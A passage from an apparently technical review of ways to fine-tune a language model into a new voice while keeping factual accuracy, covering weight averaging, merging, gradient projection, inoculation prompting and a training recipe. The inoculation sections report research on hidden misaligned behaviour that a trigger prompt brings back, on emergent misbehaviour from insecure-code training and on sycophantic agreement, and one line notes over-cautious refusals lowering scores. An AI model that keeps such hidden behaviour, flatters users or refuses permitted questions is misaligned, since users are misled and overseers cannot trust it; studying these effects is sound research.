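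Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged chat models with their pretrained versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, a mixture with 70 per cent of the chat model scored 33.0 per cent on difficult science questions, compared with 29.1 for the chat model and 31.5 for the pretrained one. Its calibration error fell from 0.320 to 0.065. The calibration gain is much more convincing than the accuracy gain, because accuracy changed by only a few points and they chose the best mixture after seeing the results. In the Gemma 3 family, accuracy rose by more than 4 points for the two largest models but only marginally for the small ones. They also warn that adding pretrained weights can weaken a model's safety training. Someone fine-tuning for style would average with the initial chat model instead, which should carry less of that risk.

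In *Disperse-Then-Merge*, Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of four copies of Llama-2-7B, each trained on a different part of a set of 326,000 chat examples. The merged model scored 50.4 per cent on MMLU and 29.1 on TruthfulQA, compared with 49.7 and 25.8 for a single model trained on the whole set. Neither gain is clearly beyond sampling error, but the merged model also did better on the other seven tests.

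If merging cancels the quirks of each part of a style corpus, as they suggest, it should also weaken facts that appear in only one part. The voice should remain because it appears in every part, but unfortunately so would a reluctance to contradict people that appears throughout the corpus.

### Removing the harmful part of each update

Gradient projection changes the direction of each update. Sun and colleagues collect one or two hundred examples for each ability they want to keep and work out which changes to the weights would affect the model's loss on them. They then subtract that part from every training update:

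$$\tilde{g} = g - U U^{\top} g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the training loss and the columns of $U$ are the protected directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. If a model had only two parameters, with $g = (3, 4)$ and a protected direction of $(1, 0)$, the update would use $(0, 4)$. The team recalculates the directions regularly because they change as the model trains.

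The safety-trained Qwen 2.5 7B scored 3.6 per cent on SimpleQA when projection protected two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, compared with 0.8 without projection and 3.3 before safety training. Its IFEval score was 63, compared with 57 without projection and 64 before training, and it kept most of its safety gains. Projection increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Some of the SimpleQA drop without projection may have come from a cautious model declining to answer, since the score counts only correct answers.

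Projection removes only the slope term from the change in the old loss and leaves the curvature term, so its good results are slightly surprising. The protection also depends on which examples are used to find the protected direction. In a related experiment, the SimpleQA score recovered to 3.2 per cent with truthfulness examples, but only to 1.9 per cent with helpfulness examples.

With gradient projection, Azarbal and colleagues also got their best result against learned agreement. When the goal is to teach a style, protecting plain factual answers might remove part of the update that teaches it, because those answers are written in a plain voice. Correct answers already written in the new style would probably be better examples to protect.

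### Asking for the style, or naming it in training

The owner can ask for the style in a system prompt without changing the weights, but this can also lower accuracy, as the warm prompts showed. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that an expert persona in the prompt lowered a model's MMLU score from 71.6 to 68.0 per cent. Small models may also follow a style prompt poorly. Marquardt and Brule found that fine-tuning on only 100 examples gave a more reliably conversational tone than prompting.

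A prompt can also go into the training examples, where it has a very different effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When they used a training prompt about capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal lettering.

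The likely reason is that the prompt already makes Spanish probable, so the Spanish words add little to the loss and training does little to change how the model writes without the prompt.

Naming the style in the training prompts makes sense only when the owner wants a voice that users can switch on, not a permanent one. If every training example includes "Write like a Victorian essayist", the model may go back to its ordinary voice when that instruction is removed. The pirate experiment worked because the researchers used the style prompt to generate the answers, then left it out of the training.

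Inoculation is more useful against traits the owner doesn't want. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still wrote insecure code, but they showed much less of the broader misbehaviour that such training usually causes. An owner could add "You agree with whatever the user believes" to a corpus of warm letters. This might protect the model's willingness to correct people, but nobody appears to have tested its effect on factual accuracy.

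Separating the essayist's voice from his beliefs would be harder. A prompt about the beliefs of 1850 also makes the prose of 1850 more probable, so it could suppress both. Even in Tan and colleagues' experiment, mentioning Spanish in the prompt made GPT-4.1 somewhat worse at learning to write in capitals, although this didn't happen with Qwen2.5-7B.

Inoculation hides a trait more than it removes it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose training could lead them to identify as Hitler. When they were trained with one inoculation prompt, they never did so in ordinary use, but they did in 90 per cent of answers when the same prompt was used again. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also concludes that the behaviour remains accessible, and that prompts bring it back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state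 similar to its state during training.

### Tests on style and on other material

Few of these remedies have been tested on both a new voice and written factual answers. The table includes the earlier experiments on warmth and pirate speech.

| Remedy | Material in the tests | Written recall of old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Style prompt at run time | Warm voices | Measured, with mixed results |
| Tone matched to each request | Warm and direct replies | Measured, with little loss |
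| The model's own answers in the new voice | Pirate speech | Not measured |
| Persona training with LoRA and a KL penalty | Eleven personas | Not measured |
| Replay of the model's own answers | New facts | Not measured |
| Training the attention layers only | Facts and general chat | Measured, with little loss |
| Averaging with the initial model | RLHF and safety data | Measured, with partial recovery |
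| Merging separately trained models | General chat | Not measured |
| Gradient projection | Safety data | Measured, with full recovery |
| Inoculation | Languages, capitals, harmful behaviour | Not measured |

### A recipe for one small model

Suppose the owner wants Llama 3.1 8B to write like the Victorian essayist by default. The evidence supports some of these steps directly and others only by inference.

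1. Ask the initial model 1,000 short factual questions and save its written answers. Ask them again with a user's wrong guess attached, then repeat both rounds with a prompt for the essayist's voice. A drop under the prompt comes from the voice and not from training, and a prompt that puts accuracy first may reduce it. (Tested with warm voices.)

2. Collect 5,000 requests covering facts, advice, mathematics and writing, and include several hundred from users who are mistaken. (Tested separately, in replay and in tone-matched data. Inferred for this voice.)

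3. Have the initial model answer them in the essayist's voice, with a description and two short passages in the prompt. Tell it to correct mistakes and to keep its usual working in mathematics. (Tested with pirate speech. Inferred for a more elaborate voice, which an 8-billion-parameter model may only manage as pastiche.)

4. Have a stronger model compare each answer with the initial model's plain one. Discard any answer that changes a fact or drops a correction, but don't repair it, because a repair could bring in facts the model doesn't know. Check the lengths too. *PersonaFactory* (2026) reports that describing the user in the prompt cut replies to about half their usual length. (Inferred.)

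5. Add about 1,000 of the initial model's plain answers for programs, translations and fixed formats, at a quarter of the usual weight. (Tested with new facts. Inferred for style.)

6. Remove the style prompt and train with LoRA at rank 8, a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 16, for one pass. Save a copy every 50 updates. (Tested for learning a voice, since the warmth study used these settings and got a clear change within about 200 updates.) Limit the correction to the attention layers. (Inferred, because the tests of this used full updates and no distinctive voice.)

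7. Train a second model in the same way on plain answers to the same requests, as a neutral control. (Tested, and it revealed a 9-point loss in this very model that had nothing to do with warmth.)

8. Repeat the first test on the saved copies and keep the earliest one with a recognisable voice. If two models disagree on 100 of the 1,000 questions, a gap of 2 points is about the smallest that chance wouldn't easily explain. (Tested as statistics.)

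9. If accuracy has still fallen, multiply the LoRA correction by 0.75 or 0.5 and test again. (Tested after RLHF and safety training. Inferred for style.) Then run the chosen version on questions that played no part in choosing it.
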